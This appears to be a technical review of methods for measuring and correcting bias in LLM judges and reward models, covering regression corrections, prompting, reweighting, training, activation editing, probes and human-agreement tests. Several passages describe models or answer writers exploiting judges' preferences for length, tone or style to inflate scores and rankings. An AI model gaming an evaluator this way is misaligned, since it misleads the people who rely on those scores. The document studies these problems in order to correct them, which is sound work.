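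Huang and colleagues therefore add a constant that sets what share of the trend to subtract. In the example with three responses, C scored 0.2 higher than B before the correction, and its expected score was 0.4 higher, so B wins only if more than half of the trend is bias. We can't determine that share from the scores and lengths alone. We also need to know how people react to length, which we can learn from their votes or from pairs of responses that differ only in length.

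### Features left out of the correction

Correcting for length leaves the judge's other preferences in place, and many of them are correlated with length. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting in its regression, lists had a weight of 0.111. Adding length cut that to 0.031, so most of the apparent effect of lists was an effect of length. Huang and colleagues found that correcting for both length and formatting gained 2.58 points on RewardBench, less than the 2.93 from correcting for length alone. They suggest the correlation between length and formatting as one reason.

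A writer can exploit this overlap. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score for a long answer and 0.5 for a confident one, and in the existing data all the long answers are confident and all the short ones are plain. Long answers then score 1.0 higher on average, and a correction for length deducts the full 1.0.

| Response | Judge's score | Deduction for length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
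| Short and plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and confident | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Short and confident | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Short, confident answers now beat both of the usual kinds, whereas before the correction they would have lost to the long ones. In real data, length and confidence overlap only partly, so the advantage would be smaller, but anyone who looked for features that the correction doesn't cover would still benefit.

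Arena's *Sentiment Control* added tone and emojis to the leaderboard's regression, which had not previously controlled for them. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the tone of each response on a five-step scale, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. Controlling for tone, emojis and the original style features lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. The leaderboard's operators described that version of Maverick as "customized" to optimize for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of Maverick's drop may come from controlling for length and formatting, but the result suggests that a model can also gain rank through a cheerful tone.

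Adding features to the regression closes such gaps one at a time, and each new feature may also remove some real quality from the scores, since a friendly answer can also be a more helpful one. The right tone also depends on the request. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. With a single weight for each tone, the regression applies the same correction to those requests as to ordinary ones.

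## Changing the judge through prompts, training or its internal signals

A developer can change how the judge reaches every verdict instead of adjusting its finished scores. The options depend on how much access the developer has. Anyone who can use a judge can rewrite its prompt, and anyone who also has labelled pairs can change how much each feature counts. Training the judge requires access to its weights, and reading or editing its internal signals requires access to its computations while it runs.

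### Prompts

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its main title with the study by Shi and colleagues, compares a minimal prompt with eight strategies for reducing bias. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, all from 2025 or earlier.

Soumik first measured each judge's biases under the minimal prompt, on pairs of responses that deserved a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response with the feature being tested, minus the share on which it picks the other. When two responses had the same content but only one used markdown formatting, the score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. For length, scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama, which preferred padded answers, to −0.12 for Claude, which preferred shorter ones. Position bias never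 exceeded 0.04.

Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Every LLM judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Compared with the two people, these judges are biased toward markdown, but the sample is small, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people liked structured answers about as much as reward models did.

The main strategies were:

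- **Swap.** The judge takes a swap test, and each flip counts as a tie.
- **Rubric.** The judge also scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5.
- **Reasoning.** The judge analyses the responses step by step before its verdict.
- **Combined.** One prompt asks for both the rubric scores and the reasoning, and the judge runs it in both orders.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that exactly match the labels, including ties, on 400 pairs of responses from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one response is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

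| Judge | MT-Bench: minimal | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: minimal | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
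| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy helped Claude and Flash most. Those two gains, and Claude's gain from reasoning alone, would remain statistically significant after a correction for 20 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained almost nothing, though with 400 pairs the study could not reliably detect effects smaller than 4 or 5 points.

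Swapping lowered every judge's agreement on LLMBar, by up to 11.1 points. Most of this loss comes from the scoring rule. LLMBar has no tied labels, so every verdict that flips with the order counts as an error, even though one of the two verdicts was right. If a tie counted as half a point, the score would equal the judge's average accuracy over the two orders, which should be close to its accuracy with one order when position bias is small. MT-Bench has tied labels, so declaring more ties can raise agreement there.

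The rubric hurt Llama more, cutting its agreement on LLMBar from 66.5% to 58.5% with a single call and no swap. Reasoning was the safest strategy because it didn't lower any judge's agreement on either benchmark.

Strategies that raised agreement did not always reduce bias. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's markdown score from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone lowered that score to 0.49. No strategy reduced the preference for length in every judge.

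### Explicit priorities

Tie Break listed the features a judge should consider but did not specify how much each should count, and it changed only flipped verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each feature an explicit weight and applied the weights to every pair. It is the closest recent test of whether knowledge of features can correct a judge.

They divide a judgement into two parts. Perception is which response the judge thinks has more of a feature, such as clarity or detail. Prioritization is how much each feature matters to the judge's verdict. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two responses to a question about home workouts was better, even though they agreed on which was more specific and which was more insightful. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave the same answer whichever response came first found response A more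 insightful.

Cao and colleagues asked 21 models to judge 50,013 pairs from 17 datasets, first overall and then on each of 87 features. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the feature comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures exclude two judges with severe position bias, and including them lowers the first figure to 83.6%. Judges that chose different winners agreed much less on some influential features, at 66.0% for whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% for factual accuracy, so differences in how judges perceive the features still matter.

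To estimate a judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, like those described earlier, that predicts the judge's overall choices from the 87 feature comparisons. Each judge labeled the features itself, whereas Calderon and colleagues had one model label them for every judge. The regression weights were stable within a judge, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between two halves of the data, but the average correlation between judges was only 0.61. That correlation was 0.58 when all the regressions used the same feature labels, so differences in how judges perceive the features can't explain why their weights differ.

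Reweighting keeps the judge's feature labels and replaces its weights with ones fitted to a chosen standard. Suppose a judge labels response A as more detailed and response B as more concise, and its weights are 0.6 for detail and 0.2 for conciseness. If nothing else differs, the log-odds of picking A are 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the judge picks A about 60% of the time. If weights fitted to people's choices are 0.2 and 0.5, the log-odds become −0.3 and the corrected verdict is B.

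Cao and colleagues fitted separate weights for each dataset on three quarters of its pairs and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The gain only partly reflects agreement with humans, because nine of the datasets contain human preferences, two contain preferences from AI models, and six have labels set by a benchmark. In RM-Bench, one of those six, differences in style are almost enough to identify the label. Excluding RM-Bench reduces the average gain from 5.49 to 3.99 points, which is more than the 0.4 to 2.5 points that Tie Break added to overall agreement on other data.

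Some of the gain may come from pooling many judgements, because a reweighted verdict draws on 174 calls, one for each feature in each order, while the baseline is the judge's ordinary verdict. A stricter baseline would apply the judge's own fitted weights to the same feature labels, so that only the weights differed.

The correction can also be only as good as its labels. In Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences, the preferred responses tended to be more verbose, while in the benchmark PPE Best-of-K they tended to be less verbose. Weights fitted to Nectar would make a judge reward verbosity whether or not people prefer it.

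### Reweighting compared with fine-tuning and rubrics

Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the judges on the same labels with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent with 256 labels per dataset and with all the training labels, about 35,000 in total.

| Judge | Unadapted | Fine-tuned, 256 | Reweighted, 256 | Fine-tuned, all | Reweighted, all |
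|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 65.70 | 67.78 | 72.94 | 69.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 66.43 | 70.80 | 73.50 | 71.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 70.96 | 72.46 | 75.65 | 74.29 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 64.81 | 70.16 | 68.48 | 72.04 |

Reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning did better on three of them when all the labels were used. Cao and colleagues suggest that an overall label gives a fine-tuned model little guidance, because it shows which response should win but not which feature was misjudged or given too much weight. Reweighting has far less to learn, since the feature labels stay fixed.

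The same restriction limits reweighting when labels are plentiful. Like the earlier linear regressions, it can't let a feature's effect depend on the query or on other features. It also can't correct a judge's mistakes in assessing the features. If a judge is wrong about which answer is accurate, giving accuracy more weight makes its verdict worse. Fine-tuning can change both how a judge assesses features and how it combines them, given enough examples.

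Reweighting can also reduce a judge's accuracy when there are very few labels. With 32 labels per dataset, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 0.83 points and of Llama-4-Scout by 0.24. In a separate test with nine judges and three datasets, 128 to 256 labels were enough to get most of the gain.

In another comparison directly relevant to Tie Break, Cao and colleagues took the six features with the largest weights in the regression on the reference labels for each judge and dataset. They either named these features in the judge's prompt and left the judge to balance them, or used fitted weights to combine the judge's labels for them.

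| Judge | Gain from naming six features | Gain from weighting six features | Gain from weighting all 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.03 | 4.79 | 5.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.40 | 4.20 | 4.84 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.53 | 2.46 | 3.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.16 | 3.78 | 5.13 |

Naming the right features helped every judge, which supports the idea behind Tie Break, but explicit weights helped three of the four judges considerably more. Using only six features also reduces the number of calls per pair from 174 to 12, although choosing them required labels for all 87 features on the training pairs.

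### Training a judge to be consistent

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a judge from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns from examples that contain a task, two answers, a rubric, reasoning and a verdict. This teaches it to apply the criteria it receives.
2. **Direct preference optimization.** The researchers change the order, length or format of the answers without changing their meaning. The model then learns to prefer a judgement that ignores the change over one that follows it. A stronger judge supplies the preferred judgement, and the current model or a weaker one supplies the other.
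3. **Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO).** The model produces several judgements of the same input, and a reward function scores each one. Training makes the judgements with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward in the third stage is meant to make pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts agree. A pairwise verdict gets 2 points if it matches the order of the two reference scores and 0 otherwise. A pointwise score gets 2 points minus its distance from the reference score, but never less than 0.

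This reward never compares the judge's verdict with the judge's own scores. Suppose the reference scores are 8 for A and 6 for B. A judge that picks A but scores both answers 7 contradicts itself, yet it still earns 4 of the 6 possible points, 2 for the verdict and 1 for each score. The training therefore improves consistency only indirectly, by moving both formats towards the same reference.

Consistency, the share of cases in which scores and verdicts agreed, accordingly rose only modestly, from 60.59% for the original model to 65.52%. Agreement with human labels rose more, from 69.63% to 76.83% on the test set of PandaLM, an earlier trained judge. Leaving out one training stage reduced the 76.83% to 74.07% (supervised fine-tuning), 75.70% (preference optimization) or 74.50% (GRPO).

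The stage aimed at bias thus contributed least to agreement with humans. It is harder to tell how much it reduced the biases themselves, because the main experiments measure agreement, consistency and speed, not the effect of order or length before and after training. The training examples come from JudgeLM, a collection of model-generated judgements, so the new judge could also pick up any preference that the stronger judges share.

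### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs to diagnose bias and also used them to retrain their four reward models. They started from pairs with a preferred and a rejected response, neither of which showed the feature in question. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, such as jargon, and the original preferred response remained the winner, so the model saw many examples in which the response with jargon lost. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon.

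The table shows how often the models preferred the version with more of each feature, and how the rate of conflict with the human majority changed, in percentage points.

| Feature | Reward models, before → after | People | Change in conflict (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | about 61% → 31% | much less often than the models before training | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 47.5% → 21.7% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
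| Length | 60.1% → 44.9% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 7.9 points lower | about 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | 89.5% → 79.5% | about as often as the models before training | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Across the five features, the average gap between the models' rate and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Only the reductions in conflict for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain.

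The method also moved the models away from structure and sycophancy, although they had not favored either more than people did. It treats every feature as a fault and uses no information about how much people like that feature. A developer should therefore run the human comparison first and retrain only on features that the model overweights.

The result for jargon also shows that a bias can disappear without judgement improving much. After retraining, the models chose jargon almost exactly as often as people did, but they were no better at telling when people would accept it. They still disagreed with the human majority on about a third of the pairs, and two judges choosing jargon at those rates would disagree on about 34% even if their choices were unrelated.

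Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same when the researchers corrected for one feature at a time. Retraining a model on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered its accuracy by about 0.9 points but kept most of the corrections.

### Editing a judge's activations

Before a language model writes a verdict, each of its layers computes numbers called activations, which researchers can record and change in an open model. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked in the activations for traces of seven biases in pointwise scoring, where the judge scores one answer at a time. These included the effects of a famous model name, a fake citation and a claimed majority opinion. The claimed majority opinion had the strongest effect. When the prompt claimed that most reviewers disliked an answer, Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points out of 10.

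The researchers recorded the activations for the same answer with and without such a cue. Using only cases in which the score had clearly moved, they combined the differences into a single direction for each bias. They then edited one layer while the judge was working:

edited activations = original activations + α × bias direction

A positive α made the judge score a clean answer much as if it contained the cue, and a negative α brought the score of an answer with the cue back close to its original value. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the result. Directions for another bias also worked less well, which suggests that the biases are partly separate inside the judge.

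Xu and colleagues present this as a test of cause and effect, not a method for correcting judges. The edit succeeds if it restores the score the judge gave without the cue, so success shows greater consistency but not closer agreement with humans.

Their measurements could be more useful as a warning that a score is biased. A simple regression on how far the activations lay along the bias directions predicted which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. It reached an AUC of 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. An evaluator could send the flagged answers to a person or another judge.

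### Reading a better verdict from the activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still holds the information needed for the right one. Without changing the judge, they trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the judge's activations to predict which response is labeled as better. The simplest version converts each layer's activations into a provisional verdict and learns to combine these verdicts, using only 41 parameters.

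The table gives average accuracy in percent for 50 open judges. The second column shows how well a classifier predicts the labels from response lengths alone.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 84.0 |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 80 | 45.6 | 75.8 |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77 | 81.5 | 86.8 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 73.9 |
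| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| PKU | 51 | 60.8 | 62.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 56.3 |

The largest gains came on benchmarks where length nearly determines the label. A probe trained on LLMBar could do well just by learning that the shorter answer usually wins there. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this with a larger probe, which reads the activations directly and reached 84.6% on LLMBar. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, it still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained relevant information that their verdicts did not reflect, but much of the reported gain came from surface features.

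On ordinary human votes from Chatbot Arena, the small probe improved on averaging over both answer orders by only 0.7 points, and averaging needs no labels. The probe also had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also cut position bias by 33% to 54% by switching off a few attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text. Switching off randomly chosen heads cut it by about 3%. Removing the direction associated with length changed the judges' length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 on their measure, but agreement with human labels did not improve. Reducing the reward models' bias about jargon likewise did not make them better at predicting what people prefer.

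With 256 labels, the probe averaged 68.2% accuracy over six judges and four benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position. Fine-tuning gave less consistent results. In one comparison with the same number of labels, the probe raised accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, while LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 72.4%. In another, retraining all the parameters of a 24-billion-parameter judge lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 65.9%, mainly because it became much worse on safety questions. The researchers had not tuned the training settings, so better settings might have avoided the loss.

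The gains in the table below come from different judges, datasets and standards, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Human labels needed | Measured gain | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined prompt (Soumik) | Prompt only | None, except to check the result | −0.5 to +11.5 points of human agreement on MT-Bench | Lower exact agreement on LLMBar for three of five judges; stronger markdown bias in Claude |
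| Reweighting (Cao and colleagues) | Prompt only | About 128 to 256 per dataset | 66.5% → 72.0% agreement with human, AI and benchmark labels | Up to 174 calls per pair; possible loss with 32 labels |
| FairJudge (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | None for training, which uses models' judgements | 69.6% → 76.8% agreement with human labels | Possible transfer of the teacher's preferences |
| Counterfactual training (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Model weights | Existing preference pairs | Conflict with people 39.4% → 32.5% | Less preference for structure than people have; small loss on RewardBench when combining features |
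| Editing activations (Xu and colleagues) | Activations, with the ability to change them | None | Scores close to those without the cue; no test of human agreement | Invalid output if the edit is too strong |
| Probe (Mukherjee and Sitaram) | Activations, read only | A few hundred from the same kind of data | 62.5% → 69.4% average accuracy, compared with averaging over orders | Slight loss on two benchmarks where length does not predict the label |

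## Choosing the human standard and checking a correction against it

Correcting a judge towards human preference moves it towards the preferences of the particular people whose choices were used as labels. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, the labels for six of the eight domains came from votes on Reddit and Stack Overflow. A response counted as preferred if it had at least 15 upvotes, had at least twice as many as its rival, and appeared later in the thread. The last condition keeps a response from winning just because it had more time to collect votes.

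Accuracy had no weight in people's choices but was among GPT-4o's top features, so correcting GPT-4o towards these labels could make it penalize errors less. Suppose response A is more accurate and B more confident. If the judge's weights are 0.20 for accuracy and 0.05 for confidence, its log-odds of choosing A are 0.15, and it picks A about 54% of the time. If people's weights are 0 and 0.15, the corrected log-odds are −0.15, and it picks A about 46% of the time. The correction would look like an improvement if human agreement were the only measure, because the judge agrees with the voters more often, but it also picks the accurate answer less often.

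### Crowd votes, experts and verified answers

Crowd preference is the right standard when the question is what users will choose, such as which film recommendation or tone they prefer. The voters should resemble the users. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that a model can match a pool of annotators as a whole without matching a smaller group within it. They suggest testing each group separately when the model has to serve all of them.

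Expert judgement suits questions where ordinary readers can't tell a good answer from a persuasive one, as in much of law and medicine. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends using experts whenever possible, and highly trained crowd-workers otherwise. If only one expert is available, it suggests also recruiting less qualified annotators and testing whether the model or these annotators come closer to the expert. Experts are expensive, however, and may not share users' tastes. A lawyer may prefer a careful answer that most readers find evasive, so an LLM judge that matches lawyers could be worse at predicting what readers choose.

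Verified correctness is the best standard for responses that a program or an answer key can check, such as code or mathematical results. However, it covers only part of what makes a response good. For example, two correct proofs can differ greatly in clarity, which an answer key doesn't measure.

Many evaluations need more than one standard. A developer could discard responses that fail a factual check and use crowd preference only to choose among the rest. When reweighting a judge's features, the developer could fit the accuracy weight to verified answers and the other weights to votes. Either approach prevents the judge from favoring confidence over accuracy just because voters did.

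### Collecting labels for the check

The labels for the check must be new. If a researcher has already used a set of pairs to estimate feature weights, choose a prompt or set a threshold, agreement on those pairs will overstate how well the correction works elsewhere. The new pairs should also come from every domain where the judge will be used, because the weights people give to features vary considerably between domains.

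How many people should label each pair depends on what the labels are for. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. About 1,000 labels in total were often enough to compare two models reliably, if they were divided sensibly between items and raters. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item, but when only the majority vote mattered, many items with a few raters each worked better. For a check against the majority, 1,000 labels could therefore cover about 330 pairs with three raters each.

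Having several people rate each pair also shows how often they agree with each other, which is the benchmark for the judge. A judge that agrees with people on 66% of pairs is doing well if they agree with each other on 67%, but badly if they agree on 90%. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises revising the grading instructions until the experts agree. It also warns that a judge can't be more aligned than the humans who built it, but this isn't a strict limit, because a judge that predicts the majority vote can match individual raters more often than they match each other.

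Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure that earlier sections used for feature labels, removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose people rate 90 of 100 responses acceptable and a lenient judge passes all of them. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is zero. In a pairwise test where each option wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.32.

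*Reliability without Validity* found kappa 33 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement over about 541,000 judgements. Some gap is built into the formula, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. With two equally common options, the gap always equals the rate of disagreement, so a gap of 33 to 41 points corresponds to raw agreement of 59% to 67%. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't make a judge worse, but it shows that some respectable-looking agreement rates are little better than guessing.

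Google's audit guidance of October 2026 also recommends chance-corrected measures. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

1. Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary.
2. Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a chance-corrected measure.
3. Use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same output.

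The second part matters most when correcting towards human preference, since judges can give stable scores and agree with each other but still be biased. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that a panel reflects diverse views. Ideally, the weights would depend on the correlation between the judges' errors, since two accurate judges would also agree most of the time.

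### The Alternative Annotator Test

The Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge is good enough to use, which human agreement alone doesn't provide. The judge passes if it represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well the excluded annotator agrees with them.
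3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the excluded annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. Equal results count towards both shares.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

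For example, suppose three annotators vote A, A and B on a pair and the judge picks A. When the third annotator is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining annotators and the third agrees with neither, so the judge does better. When the first is left out, the judge and the first annotator each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowd-workers. The choice can decide the result. If the judge does better than an annotator on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65, the judge does at least as well as the annotator on 80% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The judge wins this comparison with a margin of 0.2 (p is about 0.006) but not with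 a margin of 0.1 (p is about 0.2). A judge can therefore pass even if it does worse than each annotator slightly more often than it does better.

On every one of the ten datasets except MT-Bench, at least one of the six models passed with some prompt. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o with a plain prompt matched the majority vote on 68% of items, and the annotators agreed with each other on 66%, yet GPT-4o did not win against any annotator. This may be because the sample was small. Each annotator judged only 82 items on average, and most items had just two annotators, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with. Failing the test means the data do not justify replacing people, but it doesn't prove that the model is worse than they are.

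Results also varied within datasets. In describing images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features of color but had difficulty with asymmetry and irregular borders. A corrected judge therefore needs a separate test in each domain. With five domains and three annotators in each, the correction for multiple tests has to cover all 15 comparisons.

The alt-test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues remove this requirement in a successor, AltRA-Test. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if the replacement lowers agreement among the labels by no more than a small margin, by default 10% of the disagreement among people. If human agreement is 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement is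 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so agreement with the model's labels included has to be reliably above 0.34.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations with step-by-step prompts, and in 47% with the best of five prompts for each combination. The second figure is probably too high, because the best prompt was chosen after seeing the results. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the annotators agree too little to set a standard for a model to match. AltRA-Test also needs at least three labels per item, so it can't use votes where only one person judged each pair.

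Passing either test shows that a judge can stand in for one more annotator from the same group, on the same kind of item, with little loss. Its errors may still all favor long or confident responses. If the annotators were easily impressed by confidence, a judge with the same weakness will score better on the test.

### Correcting a reported win rate

Human labels can also correct a model's overall win rate when the individual verdicts remain unreliable. This correction needs two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of true wins that it recognizes, where a true win is a pair on which people prefer the model's response. Its specificity is the share of true losses that it recognizes. The judge reports a win for the true wins it recognizes and for the losses it misses:

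reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge reports a win rate of 65% and correctly labels 80% of true wins and 70% of true losses, the corrected win rate is (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%. Putting 70% back into the first formula gives 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.65, which matches the reported rate. Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

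Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. Let p be the reported rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. With n judged pairs, and a labelled sample containing m₁ wins and m₀ losses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ ] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

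The first term comes from the judged pairs, and the other two come from estimating the error rates. The denominator magnifies all three. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming 1,000 judged pairs and a separate random sample of 200 labelled pairs with 140 wins.

| Estimate | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reported rate | 65% | 62–68% |
| Corrected rate, if the error rates were known exactly | 70% | 64–76% |
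| Corrected rate, with error rates from the 200 labelled pairs | 70% | 57–83% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 70% | 64–76% |

The reported rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain 70%. Correction removes the bias and makes the interval more than four times as wide. Judging more pairs barely narrows the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the labelled sample.

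In the last row, the 200 human labels give a more precise answer without the judge. Lee and colleagues show that when the true win rate is near 50% and sensitivity and specificity are equal, sensitivity and specificity must be above about 85% for the corrected judge to beat the human labels alone, even with unlimited judged pairs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, met it on AlpacaEval. On Chatbot Arena, correcting GPT-4.1-mini's judgments still reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

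Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to improve them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes one version, PPI++, as

human win rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on new pairs − judge's win rate on labelled pairs)

where λ is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ at zero, the judge has no influence, so a poor judge does little harm. In Fiedler's simulations, this method held up much better than the error-rate correction when the judge was weak. Its disadvantage is that the labelled pairs must be representative. Lee and colleagues show that a basic estimator of this type becomes biased if the true win rate differs between the labelled and the new pairs, while the error-rate correction stays unbiased as long as sensitivity and specificity don't change.

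But sensitivity and specificity can change from one model to another, and tailoring answers to the judge is one way to change them. Suppose two models each have a true win rate of 50%. For the first, the judge has the usual sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 70%, so the measured win rate is 55% and the correction returns 50%. The second model writes in a style the judge favors, so the judge correctly labels 90% of its wins but only 50% of its losses, and the measured win rate is 70%. Correcting this with the first model's error rates gives (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.50, or 80%, which overstates the true win rate even more than the uncorrected 70% did.

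Fiedler found similar failures when judges graded answers as right or wrong. He measures a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model is worse. In a simulation where J differed by 0.3 between two models, using the same correction for both gave a result further from the truth than the uncorrected verdicts. Researchers should therefore estimate J on each model's own responses and report each value. If J is small or differs clearly between models, the corrected comparison is not safe to rely on.

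### Choosing the best response to one query

A judge that ranks models well may still be poor at choosing between responses to the same query. This matters in best-of-N selection, where a model writes several responses and a judge picks one to show the user. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this choice on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg used the dataset's own reference scores unchanged, so the results measure agreement with those scores, not directly with human votes.

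Across all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, which many developers would accept. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Landesberg also measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

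GPT-5's recovery was only 21.0%.

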